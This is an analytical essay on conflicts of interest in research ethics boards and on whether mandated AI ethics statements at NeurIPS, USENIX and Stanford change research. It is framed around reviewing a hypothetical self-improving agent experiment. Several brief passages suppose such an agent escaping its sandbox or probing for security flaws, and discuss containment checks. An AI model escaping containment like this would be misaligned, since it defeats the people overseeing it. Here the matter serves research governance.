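*Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (Campbell et al., 2006) surveyed a random sample of 893 board members at 100 academic institutions, with a response rate of 67.2%. Of those who responded, 36% had had at least one relationship with industry in the previous year, such as consulting, paid speaking or royalties. That share was probably no higher than among their colleagues. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cites a 2007 survey in which 53% of academic life scientists had some tie to industry, though boards also include people who do no research.

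In the survey, 78 members (15.1%) said that their board had considered a study sponsored by a company they had ties with, or by one of its competitors. This is narrower than the claim in Imaging Technology News that over a third of the doctors on review boards had ties to companies whose drugs were being tested. Of the 78 members, 57.7% always told a board official about the relationship and 23.1% never did. Sixty-two could vote, and 22 of them (about 4% of all respondents) voted on such studies at least occasionally, although the Common Rule excludes members with a conflicting interest.

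Campbell's team repeated the survey in 2014 at 115 medical schools and teaching hospitals. *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues, 2015) reports most of the results below. The figures on leaving the room, voting in 2014 and paid speaking come from the hospital's press release, in Medical Xpress' *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015).

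| Board members who | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| had a tie to industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| served on companies' speakers' bureaus | 14% | 4% |
| always disclosed a conflict, if they had one | 54.9% | 80.0% |
| always left the room for the discussion, if they had a conflict | 38% | 68% |
| voted despite a conflict, if they had one | about 35% | about 25% |
| felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study | 18.6% | 10.0% |

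The later publication gives slightly different figures for 2005 than the original. The falls in industry ties and in voting were small enough to be due to chance. The rise in disclosure probably wasn't, but few members had conflicts, so the true disclosure rate in 2014 could be from 65% to 89%. All these figures are self-reported, and by 2014 more members may have known which answer was expected.

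Neither survey shows that ties changed a verdict. In the first, 85.5% of members said a colleague's ties had never inappropriately affected that colleague's decisions, but people are poor judges of bias in colleagues they like. In 2014, more members had noticed an anti-industry slant (14%) than a pro-industry one (8%) in the way someone presented a study to the board.

### A fictitious study and three independent boards

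A university with nobody who understands AI agents might send its proposals to an independent board, outside any institution that conducts or sponsors research. Such boards often make money from their reviews. They reviewed 25% of American research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO.

GAO tested three of these boards in 2009. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They based the device on examples that federal guidance classes as a significant risk, left parts of the plan vague, and sent the plan to the boards.

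One board approved it unanimously after asking for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The board believed the investigators' claim that federal regulators had already cleared the device, though a public database showed no such clearance. The other two boards asked for so much more, including the results of animal tests that had never taken place, that the investigators gave up. A member of one of them called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

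According to ProPublica, Coast IRB approved the study. The board said it had trusted its members' professional credentials, and it later closed.

The test shows that one board failed badly, but not that money was the reason. If a client's fee were enough to buy approval, the other two boards should have approved the study too. Coast may simply have been careless. The investigators chose boards with light initial paperwork and sent nothing to a university board, so the result can't show which kind is better. The test is more useful as a warning about unchecked claims. Coast could have exposed the false clearance in minutes, but a committee reviewing self-improving AI has no public database in which to look up whether a sandbox works.

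The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it an application to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. Some companies evidently look for a fast board, though not necessarily a lenient one.

By 2023, private equity investors had bought into the independent boards, and mergers had reduced the number of boards. WCG, which helped write the MRCT Center's framework for AI, grew through such mergers. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed could distract boards from harm to participants. One expert credited the investors with encouraging other boards to hire better-qualified staff.

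In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, Lemmens and Elliot argue that commercial boards have a fundamental conflict of interest. Their opponent in the same debate replies that no data show a link between a board's profit status and the quality of its reviews. Both claims can be true, since a conflict of interest is a reason to expect bias and the missing data would show whether that bias occurs.

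### When the university has something to lose

University boards don't depend on clients in this way, but most of their members work for an institution that needs research money. The Common Rule doesn't require boards to manage this kind of conflict, though four of the five institutional boards in GAO's sample barred officials who raise research funding from serving.

*Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) draws on the same 46 interviews as Klitzman's study of central boards. One interviewee said that drug companies send more studies to institutions that review them quickly, and that everyone benefits as long as the quality of review doesn't suffer. Others were less sure that quality was unaffected. Several boards had noticed conflicts of interest involving their department or institution but felt unable to address them.

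The university's interest can also block research. At one institution, health policy researchers wanted to use employees' health records to study whether low-paid staff had the same access to care as better-paid staff. The refusal came from the president and administration, not the board, and they cited confidentiality. The interviewee who described this thought the university had a conflict of interest, because the study might have shown that it treated its workers unfairly. Confidentiality is a real concern with health records, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to the refusal.

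A university could make both kinds of mistake with self-improving agents, and in neither case would its decision depend on the danger to outsiders. It might quickly approve a run by a famous laboratory with a large grant, then refuse a much safer one because another university had just been in the news.

A board that protects its university can also look stricter than it is. Suppose the board reviewing the invented proposal tells the group to rent a cloud machine so that the agent never touches the campus network. This sharply reduces the university's own risk, but the agent can still reach the rest of the internet, and the university's security staff can no longer watch it. If the board's minutes discuss only the campus, that would suggest the board had the university's interests in mind.

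### Reviewers from the same field

Klitzman's title comes from a co-chair who said that board members and researchers were "all part of the same club". When one researcher came in to explain his study, she recalled, the men chatted as if in a locker room. She wondered whether a regional board with no personal ties would be stricter. Members can also use a review to delay a rival, and Klitzman points out that favours and grudges don't reliably cancel out.

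These conflicts are harder to manage than a consulting fee because nobody can say exactly when they begin and an employer's payroll records would not show them. Boards often let members decide for themselves whether to withdraw. One trainee doctor kept reviewing studies by senior staff in his own department, although the board had warned him that they might resent his criticism.

Reviewers who share researchers' outlook can favour their interests without any financial tie. The academics who told Field and colleagues that they doubted self-improvement would get very far might see little reason to ask what a published agent could do once a stranger was running it. That could be an honest scientific judgment and still leave the public with no one on the board to ask. Showing that it was capture would require a comparison with equally knowledgeable reviewers from another field, such as computer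 security.

### Industry ties among AI academics

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged funding from industry. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because they include only funding that authors disclosed.

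Counting authors' employers gives a higher figure. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and that the share exceeded a third in 2024. They call each such paper a conflict of interest. But the figure doesn't show how many academics hold joint posts, because a paper by a Google employee and an independent professor counts the same as one by a professor who also works for Google. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of 22 million articles across all disciplines in which few authors had both university and company affiliations, but AI may well be different.

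Neither study measures donated computing, which could matter more than a grant to a group working on agents. A professor whose experiments run on a company's free computing time might hesitate to anger that company. A group can also depend on a company without receiving a gift from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, ran on Anthropic's Claude, and a group that builds on a closed model needs the maker's continued permission to use it.

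Some of the people who know most about these systems have direct ties to AI companies. The acknowledgements of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) list Jeff Clune, one of the creators of the Darwin Gödel Machine, as a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind. Gillian Hadfield, another of the paper's academic authors, advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. These ties did not stop either of them from co-writing a paper about extreme risks from AI.

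Universities are also tied to AI companies through senior figures. In its author biographies, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes John Hennessy as a past president of Stanford and chairman of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A member of a Stanford review board might reasonably wonder how the university would react to a refusal that upset Google, though this tie is not evidence about any decision the boards have made.

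### The comparison with tobacco

The best-known argument that such ties distort academic work is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, tobacco companies funded a research council that supported independent scientists, and by 1986 the council claimed nearly 2,600 publications. Much of the work was good, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

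The industry could therefore influence science by influencing which questions scientists asked, without paying anyone to falsify a result. A review board could go wrong in a similar way if it examined an agent's sandbox honestly but never asked whether the group should publish the agent.

To measure technology companies' reach, the Abdallas looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found that 77 had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point in their careers and 72 had not, while 118 did not publish enough information to tell. The headline figure of 52% excludes those 118. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had received such money, to 73%, if all of them had. Excluding them probably exaggerates the share, because one listed award is enough to show that a professor received money,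 while showing that a professor received none requires a fairly complete CV.

The same problem affects the figure the press reported, that 58% of AI ethics faculty were looking to these companies for money. It comes from 19 of 33 professors, with the funding of another 16 unknown, and some of the 19 may have received a single award years earlier. A broader count, in which 32 of the 33 had a financial tie, includes student internships and doctoral fellowships.

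The Abdallas argue that repeated contact and the need for funding shift people's views, even if the companies don't intend to corrupt anyone. They concede that the tobacco industry's motives became known only because lawsuits forced it to release its documents, that the four universities they studied are unusually rich, and that technology has done far more good than cigarettes.

Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, an interview with Mohamed Abdalla, reports that some researchers welcomed the comparison with tobacco, but academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Other early readers told the Abdallas that peer review was enough protection. The brothers answer that medicine had peer review too, and nobody there thought it solved the problem of tobacco money. That is a good reply, but it doesn't establish that technology money has had the same effect.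 Their clearest evidence of interference is a leaked instruction to Google's own scientists to "strike a positive tone", which concerns employees rather than professors with grants.

### Keeping the knowledge without the vote

A university could bar anyone with industry ties from reviewing agent experiments, but it would lose some of its best reviewers. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a cardiologist who consulted for all the relevant companies and so could not review for the board, leaving it without the expertise it needed. The interviewee thought that in some ways a conflicted expert was better than none. Most members in the 2006 survey found it helpful to hear from colleagues who had worked with industry.

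As a compromise, the Common Rule lets a member with a conflict of interest give the board information. At one institution in Klitzman's study, a member belonged to a research group that wanted to expose healthy people to a drug. The plan had looked "a little crazy" until he explained it, but the board was still tough on his group and the discussion didn't go his way.

That board had other members who could follow the medical argument. If a professor with ties to an AI company is the only member who understands agents, the others can't tell whether the professor's explanation is sound or merely suits the company, and barring the professor from voting does little to help. The board could put its questions in writing, ask the professor to leave before the discussion, and have a second expert check the most important answers.

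The shortage is also less severe for some questions than for others. Someone who builds agents probably has ties to the companies that make the models, but someone who tests firewalls at another university may have none. For the invented proposal, the firewall tester could judge what the agent can reach and whether the isolation holds. The board would then need the professor mainly to assess the model's abilities and the scores, and it could more easily get a second opinion on those by having the tests run again.

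### Disclosure, withdrawal and outsiders

Disclosure is the simplest remedy, but it depends on honesty. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found stated links to industry in 20% of the papers it studied and undisclosed links in others. It found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time. The main language-processing conferences did not require a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, and the two suggest adding a checkbox.

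Medical boards can check some disclosures. One board told GAO that it looks up its physicians in Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay doctors. There seems to be no similar register for AI companies, so a university would have to ask applicants and reviewers about grants, shares, consulting and free computing time, then compare the answers with its own contracts.

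But a board must still decide what to do after disclosure. The Abdallas prefer to cut the ties, and suggest that universities house AI ethics separately from computer science. They reason that companies could then keep funding technical work while ethics stayed free of their money (quoted in The Register, 2021). This would suit a professor who writes about fairness, but it would work less well for reviewing agents, because it would move the ethicists further away from the people who can read the code.

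Mohamed Abdalla also proposed a central body to manage industry funding for leading universities. If companies paid into a common fund, a professor would have less reason to fear offending a particular donor. He doubted this would happen, because he expected the many senior computer scientists with close ties to industry to resist it.

Withdrawal works only if members leave the room, and in 2014 about a third of those with conflicts did not always do so. Withdrawal can also leave a meeting short of members, as happened at the University of Minnesota when its medical board's only psychiatrist stepped aside. A university with one AI specialist should arrange a substitute before the specialist first has a conflict.

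An outside member adds independence only if they attend meetings. The Common Rule lets a board vote without its unaffiliated member, but some of the boards GAO studied require that member to attend every meeting. For agent experiments, an outsider with security training would be much more useful than one who must rely on the other members' account of how a sandbox works.

Unlike the other remedies, publishing decisions would let people outside the university look for a pattern. If a board approved nine out of ten proposals from laboratories with company money and half of those from other laboratories, someone could ask why, which few outsiders can do at present. The answer might be innocent, since richer laboratories may write better safety plans. One chair in Klitzman's study opened every meeting by telling members, "What goes on in this room stays in this room." He had a reason, because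 frank criticism can damage a researcher's career, but a board could publish its verdict, its conditions and any withdrawals without saying who said what.

Recommended practices such as managing conflicts of interest are sensible precautions, but experts also told GAO there is little evidence that they lead to more ethical decisions.

### A fear without a documented case

The evidence that AI companies have captured university boards is circumstantial. Medical board members and AI academics often have company ties, and in other industries money has influenced what universities study. None of the studies behind these findings compares a university board's decisions on AI proposals with and without a company's interest at stake.

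AI companies have also had little to gain from capturing these boards. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed no board's approval, and a company that runs its own agents on its own computers doesn't need a university's permission. The lack of a known case of capture is therefore only slightly reassuring. If boards could delay experiments or block the release of an agent, companies would have more reason to care who sat on them. Some would want approval for their own work, but a company that sells access to a closed model might also welcome a board that made research on open-weight models slow and expensive.

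A university could test for bias before it gave a board this power. In the planted applications that would test whether boards notice flaws, it could randomly vary the stated funder. Some boards would read that the money and computing time come from a company that also funds their university, and others that they come from a public agency. Both versions would contain the same flaw, a password left on the test machine. If the boards were noticeably more forgiving of the company's version, that would be evidence of capture and not just of a financial tie.

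## Whether required ethics statements change research

Even a knowledgeable and unbiased board can fail to change an experiment if researchers can satisfy it with a well-written paragraph. Suppose two groups apply to run the same self-improving agent, and both write that it runs in an isolated environment, under continuous monitoring, with no foreseeable risk to third parties. One group spent a week testing every network route out of the machine before writing this, while the other wrote it in five minutes without testing anything. The board can't tell from the wording which group tested the isolation.

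A requirement turns into box-ticking when the board can easily check the form but not the thought behind it. The careful group then gets no credit for its week of work, and may even end up worse off. If it honestly reported finding a route to the internet, the board has something to object to, while the careless group's application shows no problems. The following year, applicants copy the statements that passed, and they can do the same if the board demands longer ones. This can happen without any dishonesty, since the careless group may sincerely believe that its machine is isolated.

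If researchers treat required statements as a formality, the statements should tend to be short, vague, flattering to the research and written at the last minute. But a short statement can also be an honest account of a paper with few consequences, so the texts alone can't prove that researchers wrote them only to meet the requirement.

### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include an impact statement on the possible good and bad effects of their work on others. The organisers gave little guidance and sent conflicting messages about whether ethical concerns could lead to rejection. They told authors on one page that the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but wrote in the call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

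Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted by NeurIPS. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed when authors foresaw no particular application.

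Authors opted out of the statement for a quarter of papers on machine learning theory, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. This is roughly what one would expect if authors were considering whether the question applied to them. The other three-quarters of theory papers included a statement, even though their authors could probably have opted out. Some of these authors may have had something to say, and others may have felt safer writing a few sentences than none.

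Ashurst and colleagues counted words to estimate how often authors discussed harm. Synonyms of "positive" appeared in 90% of statements and synonyms of "negative" in 80%, with averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. The gap was wider for synonyms of "strength" (60%) and "limitation" (37%). The researchers call these counts a crude proxy. An author can warn of mass surveillance without using any listed word, and "negative" also has technical meanings in machine learning. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that 80% of authors seriously considered what could go wrong.

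Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a random sample of 300 statements. They don't report what share discussed harm overall, but they describe several ways authors avoided the subject. Some listed only benefits. Others declared that their work had no negative effects, or repeated the conference's suggested sentence about having no foreseeable societal consequence. Some described benefits at length and ended with a brief caveat, such as that any method of this kind might have military uses.

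The statements also varied in how specific they were. At least a few contained detailed case studies, including one on parole decisions. Others named a broad field that the work might affect without explaining how. Almost two-thirds of the 300 mentioned who might be affected, but this includes statements that only referred to an area such as healthcare. About 10% mentioned when effects might appear, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones. Efficiency was the most common impact mentioned (30%), but authors often treated it as a technical virtue without connecting it to people's lives. Bias and fairness came up in 24% of statements and privacy in 19%.

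Twenty-one percent of the statements recommended ways to make AI safer or more effective, such as checking a method's assumptions before using it. In 24%, the authors indicated who should act to prevent harm, such as companies, policymakers or the authors themselves. One researcher did most of the coding, so these percentages depend heavily on how she read the statements.

A vague ethics statement such as "Our system could be misused" is true of almost any software. Someone reviewing a self-improving agent could do much more with a specific statement that the finished agent can install packages, run commands and search for passwords, and that the researchers have not tested whether it can find new security flaws.

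### How much work went into them

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2020. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the required statement, and just under half had spent less than one. About 16% had asked someone else for help. Respondents tended to see the statement as a burden, though some who supported the requirement said thinking it through was the most valuable part.

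An hour may be enough to write an ethics statement for a proof about an abstract algorithm, but it is too short to find out what an agent can reach on a university network, unless the research group has already checked.

Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had probably written their statements towards the end of their projects, because the statements described the effects of finished work. This was partly because the conference announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced. Authors in later years could have started earlier, so the first batch is a poor guide to how the requirement would have worked once authors were used to it.

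The requirement got researchers to write about social effects they usually left out. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a study which found that influential machine learning papers extremely rarely discussed benefits or harms to society explicitly. Taken together, the 2020 statements covered a wide range of both. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these subjects. But OpenAI was already worried about misuse of its previous model, so it might have done this work without the requirement.

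Neither analysis shows whether the requirement changed any research. To find out, someone would have to compare what authors planned before they wrote the statement with what they did afterwards. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest interviewing authors and following the statements over several years.

### From a statement to a checklist

The statement lasted a year in its original form. In 2021, the new chairs replaced the separate section with a checklist covering several research practices, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question on the checklist is "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?"

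This question is about the paper, not the research, so an author can truthfully answer yes after writing one sentence. The change also meant that any discussion of harms counted towards the page limit in 2021, as the statement had not in 2020. Authors received an extra page to compensate, but they could fill it with something else, such as another experiment. Ashurst and colleagues add that the change makes monitoring harder because the discussion may now be scattered through a paper.

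A checklist can still remind authors about a subject they would have overlooked, and it takes little time when a question doesn't apply. Several of the security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted their own conferences to adopt something like the NeurIPS list, with standard questions and space for free text.

NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers could flag papers, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets.

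Ethics review therefore had consequences for at least 11 of the 13 papers, a much higher rate than anyone could claim for the statements. But the published total doesn't separate conditions like removing a dataset, which changes what other people can use, from revising a statement, which may change only the text. The process was also small compared with the 1,898 accepted papers, and it depended on reviewers noticing a problem. The following year, NeurIPS had pairs of committees judge the same papers, and the paired committees rarely flagged the same ones.

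### Ethics at security conferences

Ethics statements spread more gradually at computer security conferences. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four leading conferences for terms typical of ethics sections, such as "review board". These terms were rare until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of accepted papers, ranging from 16.5% at one conference to 28.3% at USENIX Security. None of the four yet required every paper to discuss ethics.

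A manual count found similar results. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the same conferences in 2024 and found some discussion of ethics in 315 (27%), including 270 with a separate ethics section. Most of the other 839 papers were on subjects such as proofs, system designs and methods of finding flaws.

Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the rest. Only 159 of all 1,154 papers discussed weighing or reducing risks in light of the benefits. A few papers stated that the research followed ethical guidelines but did not name them. A paper on a self-improving agent would usually have no human subjects, which places it in the group where authors were less likely to discuss ethics unless required to.

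Neither count measures how much researchers thought about ethics. The rise in ethics terms could partly reflect growth in research on people, as Hantke and colleagues acknowledge. Sri Ramulu and colleagues write that published papers rarely reveal deeper ethical reasoning, and that research abandoned for ethical reasons leaves no paper to count. Both analyses would therefore miss a group whose ethical reflection led it to cancel a dangerous agent run.

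Three of the four conferences now have an ethics committee, and the fourth leaves ethics review to the people in charge of each subject area. USENIX Security's first committee, in 2022, had 15 experienced reviewers from different fields. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and send the authors questions through the submission system. The committee then makes a recommendation, but the chairs of the programme committee make the final decision. They may publish a controversial paper with a note about its ethics on the first page, as the networking conference SIGCOMM did with Encore.

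Researchers can use stock phrases more easily in a required ethics section than in answers to a committee's questions. For example, a committee member who asks which machines the agent could contact can see whether the reply names any. But the committee sees only the papers that reviewers flag, and technically minded reviewers may miss an ethical problem. One interviewee suggested to Hantke and colleagues that committees should also examine a random sample of unflagged papers, which would give their authors a reason to take their ethics statements seriously.

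A committee that reviews a paper after the research is done can fix only some problems. Interviewees pointed out that authors who forgot to tell a manufacturer about a security flaw can often still do so during review, but nobody can undo the mistreatment of participants.

### What the USENIX rejections measured

In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. It gave authors an extra page for the section and let them write a short explanation if their work raised no ethical issue. Hantke and colleagues, citing a message from the conference's chairs, report that over 20% of submissions in the first cycle were rejected, mainly because they lacked an ethics section. This figure presumably covers only rejections on formal grounds, since a leading conference eventually rejects far more than a fifth of its papers.

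The figure shows that the organisers enforced the rule, not that a fifth of the papers were unethical or that the rest were acceptable. A paper describing a reckless experiment would pass this check if it included two well-written paragraphs on ethics, even though a harmless proof without the section would fail.

Suppose that out of 100 papers, 10 have a serious ethical problem and 20 lack the required ethics section. If the two faults are unrelated, rejecting the 20 will remove about two of the problematic papers and 18 harmless ones. The other eight or so problematic papers have ethics sections and will go on to ordinary review.

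One interviewee observed that the papers with the most ethical problems are often by people who don't realise that ethics applies to them. These people may also be more likely to leave out the ethics section. If so, the rule would reject a disproportionate number of papers with ethical problems, though because of the missing section rather than the problems themselves. To find out, the conference would have to compare the research in the rejected papers with the research in the others.

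A fall in the rejection rate will also be misleading, because most authors make this kind of mistake only once. If only 2% of papers lacked the section a year later, the organisers would know that authors had learned to include it, but not whether anyone had changed an experiment.

Language models make it even easier to comply without thinking. Two junior security researchers admitted to taking shortcuts, including having a model write the ethics section. Another researcher, whose theoretical work didn't fit any of the conference's ethics categories, told Hantke and colleagues that they had consulted related papers and language models for advice. This seems much more defensible, because a model can suggest a danger that researchers then investigate. One senior interviewee was relaxed about the shortcuts and expected reviewers' comments to correct them over time.

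A language model can write a fluent account of how an agent is contained without any information about the university's network. In 2020, a long and specific statement was some evidence of effort, because a person probably had to write it. Researchers can no longer safely assume that, so if they repeated the NeurIPS analyses today, they would learn less from the statements' length and detail.

USENIX Security's 2026 guidelines contain four key questions, covering who might be affected, what the impacts are, how the authors reduced them and why they decided to go ahead. These would be good questions for a group planning an agent run, but conference authors answer them after the run is over, so they have a strong incentive to justify a decision they can no longer change.

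### Grant money that waits for an answer

Stanford University has tried putting similar questions to researchers much earlier. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe the first year of a review that they designed and ran with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute does not release grant money to Stanford researchers until they have completed the review. The review covers harm to society whether or not a project has human subjects, so it would cover an agent experiment.

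Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their grant proposal, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the world. They must also set out general principles for reducing these risks and explain which decisions in their project follow from those principles. Bernstein and colleagues added this second requirement because, in early versions, researchers would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. A group working on AI agents that mentioned a possible escape and called it unlikely would now also have to describe what it was doing to prevent one.

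The institute first judges the proposals on merit and forwards those it would like to fund to the panel. At least two academics read each proposal, usually one from its broad field and one with a complementary background. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, which the applicants receive without the readers' names. The panel meets to discuss the difficult cases. Some projects then pass with comments only, while other applicants must reply. The exchange continues by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied or gives up and recommends against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

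In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

Two teams made commitments in response to the panel that went beyond their original statements. When one group proposed building AI tutors, the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether the system would learn to neglect pupils who were likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present, testing with diverse groups and working with specialists in educational equity. Another group proposed sensors to measure stress at work. In their statement, the researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers could misuse the sensors, but promised only to take privacy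 seriously. After the panel asked for specific design features and a panel chair met the team, they agreed to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

The panel was less demanding with a project on models for analysing satellite images. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance but argued that such states already had the resources to build their own. A panel member objected that this rested on an assumption and that naming a danger did not prevent it, but the panel passed the project without requiring a reply. A group that planned to publish a self-improving agent could make the same argument as these researchers, and its project might also pass without a reply to objections.

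### What the Stanford researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed-grant projects and received responses from 23 of the projects. They report that 58% of respondents felt the review had influenced the design of their research. Their chart shows 26 responses, so 58% is 15 people, five of whom agreed only somewhat. Four of the six respondents who had been through the exchange with the panel reported an influence (67%), compared with 11 of the other 20 (55%). If one of those four had answered differently, the group that had been through the exchange would have had the lower percentage.

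All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, though about eight would do so only if required. This is encouraging for a compulsory process, but it doesn't show that the review changed their research.

The interviews are more informative because the interviewers asked for concrete changes. Four of the 16 researchers could name one. An engineering team had considered rebuilding its project around privacy, another researcher had changed how the team worked with local experts, and a third had paid more attention to privacy and possible misuse. Six others expected the review to shape their projects but were at too early a stage to say how. Five reported no change. The remaining researcher said the panel's points might have made a difference, but the team had already collected the data in question.

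Four out of 16 is much lower than 58%, but it isn't necessarily a poor result, because the panel had few concerns about many of the projects and a good review should not change a sound plan.

Self-reported influence is weak evidence. The respondents had just been through a process that controlled their funding, and they may have wanted to be polite or to appear open to ethical advice. Even a candid researcher can't easily tell what the project would have looked like without the review. The interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme, which should have reduced the pressure to give favourable answers. But some applicants had chosen this grant because of the review, and the institute that gave the grants also helped fund the evaluation.

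The study had no comparison group, which was hard to arrange because the requirement applied to every applicant. It also did not record researchers' attitudes or habits before the review. The results come from a single year, when the panel was new and its organisers were paying close attention. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for updates in the annual grant reports. These updates could show whether the tutoring team tested with diverse groups, and would be better evidence than a survey.

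There were signs that box-ticking could develop here too. One engineer felt that the final round of replies was busywork, because the panel only wanted an answer on file and its questions were never going to change the design. Another researcher had a better experience when the panel asked how a project on sea levels would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The panel accepted the explanation that living near an ice sheet didn't make the findings more relevant to those communities, whereas a form with a compulsory field would still have required an answer.

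### Timing, a reply and money

The Stanford review differs from a conference's ethics section in its timing, whether a person responds, and what researchers lose by ignoring it. The table adds two cases from earlier that each lacked one of these features.

| Requirement | When researchers met it | Who responded | What depended on it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS impact statement, 2020 | With a finished paper | Usually nobody | Very little | Mostly a short paragraph |
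| USENIX Security ethics section, 2025 | With a finished paper | Nobody, unless a reviewer raised a concern | Whether the paper was considered | Many rejections for missing sections |
| Ethics flags at ICLR | With a finished paper | Reviewers | Acceptance of the paper | Methods unchanged in 83% of the later versions found |
| Zurich committee's advice on the Reddit study | Before the study | The committee | Nothing binding | The researchers went ahead despite the warnings |
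| Stanford review | Before the grant | At least two academics | Release of the grant | 15 of 26 respondents reported some influence |

The comparison suggests that good advice achieves little if it comes too late or if researchers are free to ignore it. It doesn't prove this, because the cases also differ in subject, country and kind of evidence. For example, the ICLR figure comes from reading papers and the Stanford figure from asking researchers.

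The effect of timing is the easiest to explain. Researchers can remove a password from the test machine in minutes before an agent run, but afterwards they can only report that it was there. The Stanford interviewee who had already collected the data was in a similar position, even though the review came before the grant. A university might therefore need to ask its questions before researchers start preliminary work.

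It is harder to tell how much the panel's comments matter, because every Stanford applicant received them. On 26 of the 35 seed-grant projects, the panel raised an ethical issue that the applicants hadn't mentioned. Eight of these cases involved dual use, meaning that others could use the technology to cause harm. But the panel suggested specific remedies for only six projects, and some researchers complained that it hadn't told them how serious a problem was. Bernstein and colleagues list the panel members' interests, which include robotics, medical ethics and the history of technology, but not computer security. Such a panel might recognise that an AI agent could escape but not know what to do about that risk.

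A reply can also turn a general assurance into a claim someone can check. If the panel asks which server supplies the agent's packages and what else that server can reach, the applicants could still have a language model draft the answer, but they would have to name a particular machine. The university's IT office can then find out whether the answer is true.

The panel's power over funding influenced researchers even though no grant was refused. The panel could delay a grant or recommend against it, and one Stanford engineering team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it expected critical readers. Many NeurIPS authors had spent about as long on their statements, so the time alone doesn't show that the Stanford team thought harder. Unlike them, though, the team could still change its plans.

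A funder could test the value of the reply more directly by requiring a statement from all applicants, sending comments to a randomly chosen half, and letting both halves revise their plans. Experts who didn't know which applicants had received comments could then count the remaining flaws. The other half would receive comments after that count but before any money was released, so every project would be reviewed. For agent experiments, the experts could inspect the test machines as well as the documents, because applicants might correct the description but forget to correct the machine.

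Withholding a grant gives a university no leverage over a group that already has its own computers and a free open-weight model. Bernstein and colleagues answer concerns about academic freedom by noting that researchers can seek funding elsewhere, but doing so also lets researchers avoid the review. An annual report would come far too late for an agent that rewrites itself over two weeks. If the group needs the university's computing cluster, the university could first release enough time for a short trial run, and release the rest only after its security office had read the logs and tried to break out of the sandbox.
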